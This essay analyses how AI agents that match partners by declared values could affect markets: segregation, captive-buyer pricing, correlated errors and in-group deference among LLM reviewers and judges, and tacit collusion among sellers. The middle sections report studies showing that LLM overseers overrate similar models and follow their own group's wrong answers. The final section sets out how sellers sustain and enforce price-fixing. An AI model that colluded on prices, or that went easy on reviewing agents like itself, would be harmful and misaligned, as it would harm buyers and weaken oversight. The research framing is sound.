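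In Schelling's model, when members of a new group enter an area one at a time, the second joins the first and the rest follow, even if each wants only a few neighbors from its own group. A third group of agents might gather on one platform in the same way, even if its members don't strongly object to other agents.

A long list of suppliers doesn't guarantee real choice either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that agents can make both sides of a market look busy when participants can't verify one another's quality. If only 200 of the 1,000 suppliers were genuine, the five-value filter would leave about six genuine ones.

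### Sellers with captive buyers

A seller gains market power when buyers refuse to deal with its competitors, even if it doesn't coordinate prices with anyone. Suppose 100 buyers each want one item that is worth $100 to them and costs nothing to supply. Two sellers offer it, one privacy-first and one openness-first. Twenty buyers will deal only with the first and 20 only with the second, while the other 60 buy from whichever is cheaper. *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (Tekdir, 2026) sets out the standard model of such a market.

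Each seller can sell only to its 20 captive buyers at $100 and earn $2,000. It can also cut its price to compete for the other 60, but never below $25, because selling to all 80 at that price would earn only the same $2,000. Both sellers vary their prices between $25 and $100, since a predictable price would be easy to undercut. Together they earn $4,000 on average, or $100 for each captive buyer. If no buyers were captive, competition would drive the price down to cost, which is zero here.

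Captive buyers pay about $46 on average, and the rest pay about $36. The 60 buyers who refuse nobody therefore bear much of the cost of other people's filters.

If buyers' declarations are public and sellers can work out from them which buyers would reject the rival, they can charge those buyers $100 and compete only for the others, who then pay nothing above cost. The sellers still earn $4,000, but all of it now comes from the 40 buyers with filters. Tekdir shows that when demand falls as prices rise, separating captive buyers completely from the others is the worst arrangement for buyers at any given level of industry profit. A principal with a hard filter therefore has a reason to keep its conflict list private until sellers have quoted a price.

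Unequal groups push prices up further. Suppose 40 buyers are captive to one seller and 10 to the other. The larger seller has more to lose by cutting its price, so a third of the time it gives up on the remaining 50 buyers and charges $100. *Pass-through with Price Dispersion* (2026) calls the resulting protection for the smaller seller a "price umbrella". The smaller seller earns about $2,670, compared with the $1,000 it could get from its captive buyers alone. Together, the sellers make about $6,670. They would make $5,000 if the 50 captive buyers were split equally between them.

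All of this depends on how few sellers pass the filter. A privacy-first buyer who can choose among ten privacy-first sellers is hardly captive. But adding sellers doesn't always help buyers. *Patterns of Competitive Interaction* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2021) shows that a new rival can make the contested buyers so unprofitable that existing sellers focus on their captive customers and raise prices.

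### Political sorting in human trade

People sort by politics when they hire, work and shop, though the size and duration of the effect vary a great deal. For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, Karen Gift and Thomas Gift (2015) sent 1,200 résumés to employers in two American counties, one very liberal and one very conservative. Applicants who revealed they belonged to the locally unpopular party got fewer replies than those who revealed no party, while belonging to the popular party brought no significant advantage. Employers in this experiment seem to have penalised opponents more than they rewarded allies, which is closer to screening against a conflict list than to searching for shared values.

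In *Politics at Work*, Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso (2022) studied business owners and workers in Brazil who belonged to political parties between 2002 and 2019. Owners disproportionately employed members of their own party, and this sorting was stronger than sorting by gender or race. Those employees earned more and were promoted faster despite being less qualified, and the firms that sorted most grew more slowly than comparable firms. The slower growth is consistent with the idea that choosing from fewer candidates hurts firms, although badly run firms might also be more inclined to hire political allies.

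The evidence on boycotts is mixed. After France opposed the Iraq war in 2003, some Americans called for a boycott of French wine. *Consumer Boycotts* (Chavis and Leslie, 2009) estimated that weekly sales fell by 26 percent at the peak and 13 percent over six months. *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz, 2007) found no effect and attributed the apparent fall to seasonal patterns and a decline that had begun earlier. In 2020, the head of the food company Goya praised President Trump, which prompted calls to boycott the brand and to support it. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) found that sales rose by 22 percent but returned to normal within three weeks.

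An agent's filter could easily have a larger and more lasting effect. Shoppers forget, go back to their usual brands, and don't know the politics of most companies they buy from. An agent can check every seller's card at every purchase, and its filter stays until somebody changes it. But these studies concern party politics and highly publicised disputes, and a principal who would never hire a political opponent may not care whether a supplier publishes its terms. Employers also have to work with the people they hire, so they have a reason to care about politics that a buyer of printer paper doesn't. The human evidence makes it plausible that some principals will want such filters, but we can't use it to predict how many.

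### The case for separation

Some separation is harmless. Schelling's example was college professors, who often live near one another because they like academic neighbourhoods and hear about houses from colleagues.

Principals may also be entitled to refuse. A person who won't buy from a company that sells customer data doesn't owe that company an explanation, and it's hard to see why that should change when an agent does the shopping. The argument is weaker for a business that refuses customers, particularly if it provides something essential or if a declared value is a proxy for religion or ethnicity. It's also weaker when the filter was the agent's default setting rather than the principal's choice.

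A separate market can serve minority values better than a mixed one. In the market of 100 agents, an openness-first agent that meets others at random needs an average of about 3.4 meetings to find one of its own kind, while a privacy-first agent needs about 1.4. On a platform of their own, openness-first agents would each need only one. They could also share a public price record, which would be of little use if most agents kept their terms private. But each would have only 29 potential partners, so the platform would suit them only if those partners could supply most of what they needed.

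In Currarini and colleagues' welfare analysis, the best level of segregation depends on what people value. If friends of the two types are substitutes and people prefer their own, complete segregation gives the highest total welfare. If people also want some friends of each type, an equal mix is best unless their bias is strong. They consider the model too simple to guide policy. For agents, the value of mixing would similarly depend on whether the other group offers anything their own can't. It might be worth working with a specialist supplier or an independent reviewer despite considerable disagreement over values.

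Strict filters are more practical for agents than for people because agents can search many more suppliers. A person who investigated 20 suppliers would find, on average, fewer than one that agreed on all five values, while an agent could check all 1,000 and find 31. Lucier and colleagues prove that lower search costs improve learning in the market and leave buyers better off in the long run if prices and the depth of inspection stay the same. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect lower search costs to intensify competition but suggest that many agents searching at once could cause congestion.

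Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population for a match on their owners' behalf but represent those owners slightly inaccurately. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on the clones. Long lists of values could have the same problem, since each entry is another chance for the agent to misstate what its principal wants. Easier search also doesn't add suppliers to the market, so the buyer who holds the minority position on all five values will still have about two to choose from after an agent checks all 1,000.

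## How matching can weaken the checking of errors

Agents that deal with each other may catch each other's errors or misconduct. For example, a buyer's agent might compare an invoice with the order and see that the seller's agent has charged for delivery twice. Matching could weaken this *cross-checking* in three ways. Similar agents may make the same mistakes, agents may defer to members of their own group, and agents outside the group may never see the work.

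### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

Suppose two agents review the same contracts and each misses 10 percent of the faults. If their mistakes are independent, the second agent misses 10 percent of what the first one missed, so 1 percent of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 10 percent get past both.

*Error correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly two agents tend to make the same mistakes, from 0 for independence to 1 for identical errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how it combines with individual error rates. If the reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, the share that both miss is

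p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. At a ρ of 0.6, 6.4 percent of faults get past both reviewers, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. The rate is the same as if the two gave one shared verdict on 60 percent of the faults and independent verdicts on the rest.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Faults both miss, per 1,000 | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
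|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

A second reviewer's independence can matter more than its skill. If the second reviewer misses only 5 percent of faults but has a ρ of 0.6 with the first, 4.4 percent of faults get past both. With an independent second reviewer that misses 40 percent, 4 percent get past both.

### How often language models err together

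*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13 and 33 percent. These figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong and leave out how often that happened, so they aren't values of ρ.

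Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they shared neither company nor architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

A model tends to mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions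 of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Better models may therefore improve cross-checking less than their individual scores suggest. For example, two reviewers that each miss 2 percent of faults, with a ρ of 0.6, together let 1.2 percent through, which is more than the 1 percent let through by two independent reviewers that each miss 10 percent.

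*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured ρ, the correlation between pairs of judges. It averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the 0.6 in the example is at the top of the observed range. Under a standard formula, k judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the wrong labels on those items came from a shared tendency to see contradictions that weren't there.

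Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing reviewers from different model families helped surprisingly little. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average ρ was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, ρ also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

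The formula explains why, since correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest came from the models' individual error rates, which changing families doesn't necessarily lower. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a principal would learn more by testing a particular pair than by asking who made the models.

Testing a pair of reviewers for shared errors normally requires known answers, since two reviewers that agree may both be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues propose a method that partly avoids this requirement. They show each model a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error. It therefore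 gives a minimum for shared errors, which can be far too low for models that rarely contradict themselves.

### Do shared values imply shared errors?

None of these studies varied the agents' values. Kim and colleagues linked shared errors to the models' company, architecture and accuracy, and declaring a value changes none of these. Two agents that both declare privacy as their top value but run on unrelated models have no obvious reason to misread the same date.

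Matching on values could still raise error correlation indirectly if agents with the same declaration tend to run on the same family of models. The effect would probably be small. Suppose matching raised the share of reviewing pairs from the same family from 30 to 80 percent. If each reviewer missed 10 percent of faults, and the error correlation ρ was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, the number of faults both reviewers missed would rise from about 36 to 41 per 1,000.

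Values may matter more by shaping what a reviewer looks for. Suppose a contract omits a warning that somebody outside the deal needs. Two privacy-first reviewers might both consider the omission good practice, whereas an openness-first reviewer would query it. Suppose also that one fault in 20 is of this kind, that both reviewers always overlook such faults, and that each misses 10 percent of faults overall. About 5.3 percent of faults would then get past both, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.47, even if their other mistakes were independent. A small blind spot from shared values could therefore do more damage than a shared model family.

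This is a conjecture about how agents apply their values. To test it, researchers could give different values to several reviewers running on one model and record which planted faults each pair missed. Kim, Goel, Gorbett and their colleagues tested questions and claims with known answers, where a reviewer's values would seldom matter.

### Deferring to one's own group

Reviewers that would make different mistakes alone may make the same one after seeing each other's answers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested this with 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, from comparing the lengths of lines to logical deduction. Each model first answered questions alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. The model then saw each of these questions again, along with the same scripted wrong answer attributed to each of seven other participants.

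In some trials, the prompt put the model in a group and labelled each participant as a member of that group or another. The two groups were Blue and Green (an arbitrary split), AI systems and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models. In other trials, one of the seven participants gave the correct answer. The table shows how often models switched from their correct answer to the majority's wrong one, averaged over the three pairs of groups.

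| Majority giving the wrong answer | Participant giving the correct answer | Model answers at once | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups mentioned | None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | None | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Own group | From own group | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Own group | From other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Other group | None | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Other group | From own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |
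| Other group | From other group | 8.3% | 5.3% |

When models answered immediately, a majority from their own group was more than twice as likely to mislead them as one from the other group. Most of that gap came from models following the other group less often, rather than following their own more often. This drop was largest when the groups were arbitrary colours, where only 4.2 percent of answers followed the other group. Models' conformity to their own group increased much less than people's did in a 1990 experiment, where it rose from 32 to 58 percent when the majority came from the participants' own group.

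The models' response to a correct outsider is more worrying for cross-checking. They became more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer when an outsider contradicted it, whereas people in Solomon Asch's experiments conformed far less once a single participant gave the right answer. A warning from an incompatible agent might therefore strengthen the mistake it was meant to correct.

Reasoning step by step removed most of these effects. It halved conformity even without groups, and the average differences between a majority from the model's own group and an unlabelled one were no longer statistically significant. Small differences remained for the arbitrary colours, and a correct participant from the model's own group still helped it resist a wrong majority from the other group. Leading agents usually reason before they act, and the models in this experiment had at most 72 billion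 parameters, so the effect on the strongest agents may be slight. But Soffer and colleagues point out that operators often limit reasoning to save money, which could bring the bias back.

Suppose the contract reviewers' own mistakes are independent, but the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict before deciding. When the first misses a fault, the second might miss it too, or might spot it and then defer. At the rates for immediate answers, about 25 faults per 1,000 would get past two reviewers from the same group and 17 past two from different groups, compared with 10 if the second decided alone. At the rates for answers with reasoning, the figures would be about 17 and 15. These are probably overestimates, since one colleague should exert less pressure than seven.

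Soffer and colleagues also tried labels closer to declared values, describing participants as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" in one version and "safety-audited" or "unaudited" in another. When the prompt said nothing about the model's own status, the model followed a wrong majority 19.6 percent of the time if the majority had the safety label and 6.2 percent of the time if it did not. When the prompt said that the model had the label too, the rate for majorities with the label rose to 23.5 percent. It reached 35.8 percent when a participant without the label gave the correct answer.

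Models thus treated the label as a reason to trust whoever had it, and they also gave extra weight to participants with the same status as their own. A declaration such as "safety first" could have both effects in a market, although anyone can make one.

### Right answers from the wrong peer

Because Soffer and colleagues kept only questions that the models could answer alone, distrust of a mistaken majority always helped. The same distrust would do harm when outsiders know something the agent doesn't. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between two peers, either of which could be right. They gave an agent a persona, such as a software engineer who values logical reasoning, and showed it answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona.

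The table gives the accuracy of three models on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions when the two peers' personas differed the most.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from the similar peer raised accuracy by 34 points for GPT-4o and 25 points for DeepSeek-V3, while a correct answer from the dissimilar peer made hardly any difference. When Lei and colleagues hid the peers' personas, the favouritism almost disappeared, so the descriptions were causing it. It was also strongest in the subjects that were hardest for GPT-4o, where a second opinion should be most useful.

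The agents may have had some reason to consider their peers' personas. In one sample prompt, the similar peer is a data scientist and the dissimilar one an artist, and a software engineer might sensibly trust the data scientist on a technical question. Expertise probably can't explain the whole pattern, because the personas came from a large and varied collection and the similar peer wouldn't always have been better qualified. But the experiment varied occupation, outlook and interests together, so it doesn't show how much a difference in values alone would matter.

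### When outsiders stop seeing the work

Matching by declared values can weaken error checking because agents deal less often with partners who would notice mistakes their own group misses. In the market of 100 agents, about 30 percent of a privacy-first agent's deals would be with openness-first partners under random matching, but only 7 percent would be at an assortativity coefficient, r, of 0.76. If a privacy-first agent had a fault that only openness-first agents would notice, it would meet one after about 14 deals on average, compared with about three under random matching. An openness-first agent with the opposite fault would meet a privacy-first partner after about six deals, so such faults would go unnoticed for longer in the larger, privacy-first group.

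News of a fault must then reach other agents. *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008) shows that the effect of homophily on this depends on how agents communicate. If agents pass a message to everyone they know, homophily doesn't change the average time it takes to arrive. It changes who hears first, but a few links between groups are enough to carry the message across.

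Homophily is a much greater obstacle when agents form opinions by averaging those of their contacts. Suppose agents in two groups of equal size repeatedly update their estimates of how reliable a seller is, and nine tenths of each agent's contacts are in its own group. In each round, each group's average moves a tenth of the way towards the other's, so the gap shrinks to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of its previous size. The gap takes 21 rounds to fall below 1 percent of its original size. If only six tenths of each agent's contacts were in its own group, it would take three rounds.

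Having more contacts doesn't help if the share of outsiders stays the same. An agent with 18 contacts in its own group and two outside it gets a tenth of its information from outsiders, as does an agent with nine and one. Software that made it easier to find similar partners could therefore speed up the spread of messages but slow down agreement. Golub and Jackson compared their predictions with friendship networks from more than 80 high schools and found a good fit.

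Each round multiplies the gap between two groups' opinions by r, whatever the groups' sizes, as long as agents mix freely within their groups and weigh all their deals equally. The two platforms that separated after one agent moved had an r of about 0.2, so the gap between their groups would fall below 1 percent of its original size in three rounds. At an r of 0.76, this would take 17 rounds. At 0.96, the figure that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found for politics with one model, it would take 113.

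Slow agreement can help, since separation also delays the spread of false accusations. Agents could also avoid averaging by publishing evidence of a fault for everyone to read, though privacy-first agents would be reluctant to do that.

People can also fail to learn because nobody like them has tried something. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (Aybas and Jackson, 2026) models people who decide whether to take a risk after seeing how it turned out for friends. A similar friend's experience is more informative, but similar friends may all have avoided the risk, leaving no experience to learn from. Homophily therefore impedes learning when people have few friends and improves it when they have many.

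For agents, the risk might be hiring a new kind of supplier. If 2 percent of a group had tried one, an agent that consulted three members would have a 6 percent chance of finding at least one with experience, and an agent that consulted 100 would have an 87 percent chance. Agents can easily consult many others, so they may be better able than people to learn within a group, as long as at least a few members experiment and report the results.

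### Communities with mixed values

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, varied agents' values while running every agent on the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. The communities had 4, 10 or 30 agents, and agents acquired their values by reflecting on stories about ethical dilemmas. Some communities shared one broad orientation, such as concern for others or for security and tradition, some had a balanced mix, and some had no assigned values. For 25 rounds, the agents chose whom to talk to, and then each proposed two rules for the community.

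Agents with a single value formed close groups with others who shared it, and few agents connected one group to another. This happened without any compatibility check or hard filter. Agents with two related values also formed groups, but their overlapping values linked the groups. A market in which agents declare several values might therefore stay better connected than one in which each agent declares only one.

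Balanced communities scored highest for the depth of their conversations and the quality of their rules. Communities with one orientation covered fewer topics and had more blind spots, but still did better than those with no assigned values. Communities of agents with two values proposed 20 to 30 percent more high-quality rules than communities of agents with one.

Huang and colleagues also report that extreme differences made communities unstable, but they don't say how unstable or at what point the instability began. The scores they describe kept rising up to the fully balanced communities, though the last gain was smaller. The experiment is therefore little help in judging how much diversity is too much. It is also weak evidence about accuracy, because the agents were talking and proposing rules rather than looking for faults in work with known answers.

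Which values agents share may matter as much as whether they share them. *Human Values Matter* (2026) describes simulations in which researchers strengthened or weakened one value in every agent in a community. Strengthening benevolence made the community more stable, strengthening tradition made it less stable, and changing some other values had almost no effect. A group matched on benevolence could therefore be more stable than one matched on tradition, even if both received the same compatibility score.

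### The case for like-minded reviewers

A reviewer must persuade as well as find faults, and the experiments offer some evidence that agents are more persuasive to peers who resemble them. In Lei and colleagues' study, agents made much better use of a correct answer when it came from a similar peer. Sakamoto and colleagues' agents generally trusted partners more when they had the same values, and Del Giudice and colleagues found that teams divided by visible labels needed more rounds and succeeded less often. A team that spends its time arguing about the purpose of its work may never check it.

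How much this matters depends on how strongly the reviewer's errors correlate with the agent's. Suppose an agent and its reviewer each err 10 percent of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, a like-minded reviewer would catch 36 percent of the agent's mistakes, while a reviewer whose errors were independent of the agent's would catch 90 percent. An agent that accepted only 40 percent of the independent reviewer's corrections would fix as many mistakes as one that accepted all of the like-minded reviewer's.

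But completely independent language models are rare. With the correlations reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a reviewer with the average correlation would catch 55 percent of the mistakes, and one with the lowest would catch 76 percent. The agent would have to accept about 73 percent of the less similar reviewer's corrections to fix as many mistakes as it would with the more similar one. An agent that distrusted outsiders could easily accept fewer.

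Agents that readily accept advice from similar peers are also more likely to accept their bad advice. When Lei and colleagues showed GPT-4o a single wrong answer to a difficult question, it adopted the answer 38 percent of the time if it came from a similar peer and 31 percent of the time if the same answer came from a dissimilar one. Agents that trust each other this readily need some other protection against shared mistakes. They might, for instance, commit to their own verdicts before comparing them. Wu and Ito, in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, make a related argument that agents adapt better to changing conditions if they exchange information but decide separately, because the group keeps some of its diversity.

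Agents can also share an aim but differ in other ways. Two reviewers might both want a contract to protect a client's data, but run on models with different weaknesses and look for different faults. The conflict rule would let them work together, while the overlap rule could penalise the differences that make the second review useful.

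## Why similar sellers may find it easier to collude

Matching by declared values can bring together the rival sellers that collusion requires, even though it pairs buyers with sellers and rivals may never run a compatibility check on each other. Sellers that declare the same values may gather on one platform or join one trading group, where they meet often and can observe each other's conduct. Buyers' filters may also leave each buyer with fewer eligible sellers, so fewer rivals have to refrain from undercutting for the price to stay high. Sellers can also use declared values to divide customers. Privacy-first sellers can leave openness-first buyers to openness-first sellers, in the hope that those sellers will leave privacy-first buyers to them.

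A seller with captive buyers can charge them more without help from its rivals. When sellers collude, each gives up sales it could win now because it expects its rivals to do the same later.

### How patient sellers must be

Suppose two sellers offer the same item, which costs $60 to supply and is worth $100 to each of the 100 buyers who arrive every day. Competition would push the price down to $60 and leave no profit. If both sellers charge $100, each serves 50 buyers and earns $2,000 a day. A seller that charges a few cents less takes all 100 buyers and earns almost $4,000 that day, but its rival competes from the next day on, and neither makes a profit again.

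Whether a seller resists that temptation depends on its *discount factor*, δ, the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to the next day's profit relative to today's. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, compare the value of colluding with the value of undercutting. Let πC be a seller's daily profit while both collude, πD its profit on the day it undercuts its rival, and πN its daily profit under normal competition. Colluding forever is worth πC + δπC + δ²πC + …, which equals πC / (1 − δ). Undercutting is worth πD today and πN on every later day, or πD + δπN / (1 − δ). Colluding is worth at least as much when

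δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN).

For the two sellers, this is (4,000 − 2,000) / (4,000 − 0) = 0.5. If there are n identical sellers, each gets 1/n of the collusive profit and can take all of it for one day, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Five sellers need a δ of at least 0.8. If every buyer uses a hard filter that excludes the same three of them, the remaining two need only 0.5. At a δ of 0.6, the filter would let sellers keep the price at $100 in a market that would otherwise be competitive.

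The filter matters much less if prices change daily and everyone can see them. A δ of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25 percent per period, and no ordinary business faces a daily rate that high. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, more than 3,000 sellers with daily prices would satisfy the condition.

The number of sellers matters again if price cuts can stay secret. If rivals take T days to notice a cut, the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that a new product will wipe out the sellers' business, so δ is 0.99 even without interest. Five sellers could then sustain the high price only if they noticed price cuts within 22 days, while two sellers could take up to 68 days. For agents that can reprice at any moment, a filter that removes rivals therefore increases the risk of collusion most where discounts are hard to see.

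### Agreeing without talking

Sellers patient enough to sustain a price of $100 could also settle on $80 or $95, and under tacit collusion they can't discuss which. Similar costs make it easier to find a price that suits everyone. They also make the arrangement more stable. Suppose one seller's costs fall to $40 while the other's stay at $60. In a price war, the lower-cost seller can charge just under $60 and still earn $2,000 a day. It earns $3,000 by colluding and $6,000 by undercutting, so it now needs a δ of at least (6,000 − 3,000) / (6,000 − 2,000) = 0.75.

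*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the evidence on *cartels*, groups of rivals that explicitly agree to fix prices or restrict output. In one example, American macaroni makers failed to collude in the 1930s, even though the law was unusually tolerant of collusion at the time, because large firms with low costs wanted a very different price from small firms with high costs. Two studies that compared many cartels also found that cartels raised prices more when their members had similar costs.

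None of this evidence is about values. Two privacy-first sellers can have very different costs, and either could have the same costs as an openness-first seller. A shared value would help sellers agree on a price if it made their costs more alike, perhaps because both gave up the income from selling customer data. It would help more directly if it came with a pricing rule such as "no discounts".

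Declared values could make it easier for sellers to divide buyers between them. If one seller takes the 70 privacy-first buyers and the other takes the 30 openness-first buyers, neither has to propose the split, and a sale to the wrong group is a clear sign of cheating. But an unequal split is harder to sustain. If buyers would accept the cheaper offer regardless of values, the seller with 30 percent of them needs a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.7, because it has more to gain by undercutting. Human cartels often divide the market. In four samples of American cases that Levenstein and Suslow compare, 26 to 35 percent allocated customers, territories or production quotas.

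### Detecting and punishing price cuts

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels are unstable because each member profits from cutting its price in secret. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter challenged the idea that recurrent price wars show that a cartel has failed. Sellers that can't observe each other's output can't tell cheating from a fall in demand, so they sometimes have to start a price war even when nobody has cheated. The threat of these wars deters members from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow point out that, under this theory, cartels also have good reason to collect information, which discourages cheating and avoids needless price wars.

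Suppose a seller that normally gets 50 orders a day gets only 30. If the platform publishes total orders, the seller can tell a quiet day, with 60 orders in total, from a day with 100, which suggests that its rival has been offering discounts. Cartonboard makers in Europe got this information from Fides, a Swiss company that collected their reports on orders, production and sales and sent back the totals. Trade associations, which often gather such figures, were involved in 23 to 44 percent of the American cases.

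How easily similar sellers can collude therefore depends heavily on which value they share. Openness-first sellers can see every discount their rivals give, whereas privacy-first sellers can secretly undercut each other. A compatibility check might give an openness-first pair and a privacy-first pair the same score. Openness also makes undercutting more profitable by helping buyers find the cheaper seller, but Ivaldi and colleagues list market transparency among the conditions that make collusion easier. Decision logs could also make collusion easier if rivals can query them.

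A punishment has to hurt the seller that cheated without costing the others too much. A price war hurts every seller. The citric acid cartel of the 1990s instead made a member that had sold more than its quota buy from one that had sold less. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a plan for handling variations in demand were significantly less likely to break up, and that retaliating against suspected cheats made a breakup more likely.

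A value-based group could offer a cheaper punishment. If a privacy-first trading club expelled a seller for discounting, the seller would lose every customer who buys only from members, and the remaining members would gain those sales. The club might also bring the same sellers together in several markets, which makes collusion easier. Suppose two sellers have one market to themselves and face a third seller in another. Ivaldi and colleagues show that they can keep prices high in both markets with a δ of 0.6, whereas three sellers in a single market would need 0.67. The two sellers give the third a generous share of the market they share with it, and neither of the two cheats because it would lose too much across both markets.

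### Mavericks and newcomers

A *maverick* is a seller whose costs, product or impatience make it unwilling to go along with a high price. Suppose two of three sellers have a δ of 0.8 and the third has a δ of 0.5. With equal shares, the third would undercut the others. But the patient sellers need only 20 percent of the market each, so they could keep the third from undercutting them by leaving it up to 60 percent. This would fail only if the third seller's δ were below 0.4. Impatience seems to matter in practice too. In a sample of international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that market interest rates had little effect on stability, but that individual members' financial weakness was an important cause of breakup.

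The economist Jonathan Baker has argued that a merger can make collusion more likely by removing a maverick. A hard filter could do the same without a merger. Suppose one seller in five is a maverick that would never collude, and the filter selects for a value unrelated to collusion. If the filter cuts a buyer's eligible sellers from five to two, the chance that at least one of them is a maverick falls from 67 percent to 36 percent.

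New entrants may threaten cartels more than cheating does. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed case studies of 19 industries and found that entry by new firms ended just over a third of cartel episodes, disputes over the terms of the agreement about a quarter, and cheating less than a tenth. Internal conflict appears more important in broader samples, where cheating and disagreement together account for 24 to 59 percent of breakdowns.

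In the market with 100 buyers a day, a newcomer with costs of $60 could charge $95 and take every sale. A hard filter would stop it only if it couldn't or wouldn't declare the required value. This barrier is weak because the newcomer could get around it by lying, and the lie could benefit customers by letting in a cheaper seller. The barrier is much stronger if existing sellers decide who may join their group, because they could turn away a discounter and give its values as the reason.

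Shared status can also protect a newcomer. In *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, Podolny and Scott Morton (1999) studied British shipping cartels between 1879 and 1929. They found that cartels were 40 percent less likely to wage a price war against an entrant whose owner had high social status. This is suggestive at best, since a simpler analysis in their supplement, based on 49 observations, estimates the effect imprecisely. Customers may gain little from a newcomer that the cartel welcomes if the newcomer adopts the cartel's prices.

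### When buyers or sellers already follow shared values

Jews who observe Passover avoid leavened bread during the holiday and buy matzo made to religious requirements, so they cannot substitute cheaper ordinary crackers. In 1990, a US grand jury indicted the matzo maker Manischewitz for conspiring with unnamed others to fix prices between 1981 and 1986. According to JTA's *Firm allowed to plead no contest to matzah price fixing charges*, the alleged conspirators sold about $25 million of Passover matzo products in that period. Manischewitz denied the charge, but a judge allowed it to plead no contest, which counts as an admission of guilt in that case only.

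An earlier lawsuit concerned the exclusion of a rival. JTA's *Millions in matzos juggled in anti trust litigation* reports that a dealer testified that Manischewitz would supply him for the 1922 season only if he took no goods from a competitor, Weinberger. Strict requirements can leave buyers with few alternatives, but neither case shows that the sellers' own beliefs helped them to collude.

Acting on a shared value can also restrict supply directly. In 2002, United Egg Producers, an American trade group, adopted animal welfare standards that included more space for hens. If a standard gives each hen a third more space, the same barn holds a quarter fewer hens. Grocery chains and food manufacturers separately sued egg producers, alleging that they had conspired to limit supply. Winston & Strawn's *Conspiracy claims against egg producers laid to rest by jury* (2020) reports that a Pennsylvania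 jury rejected the grocery chains' claims. An appeals court upheld the result, according to United Egg Producers (2021).

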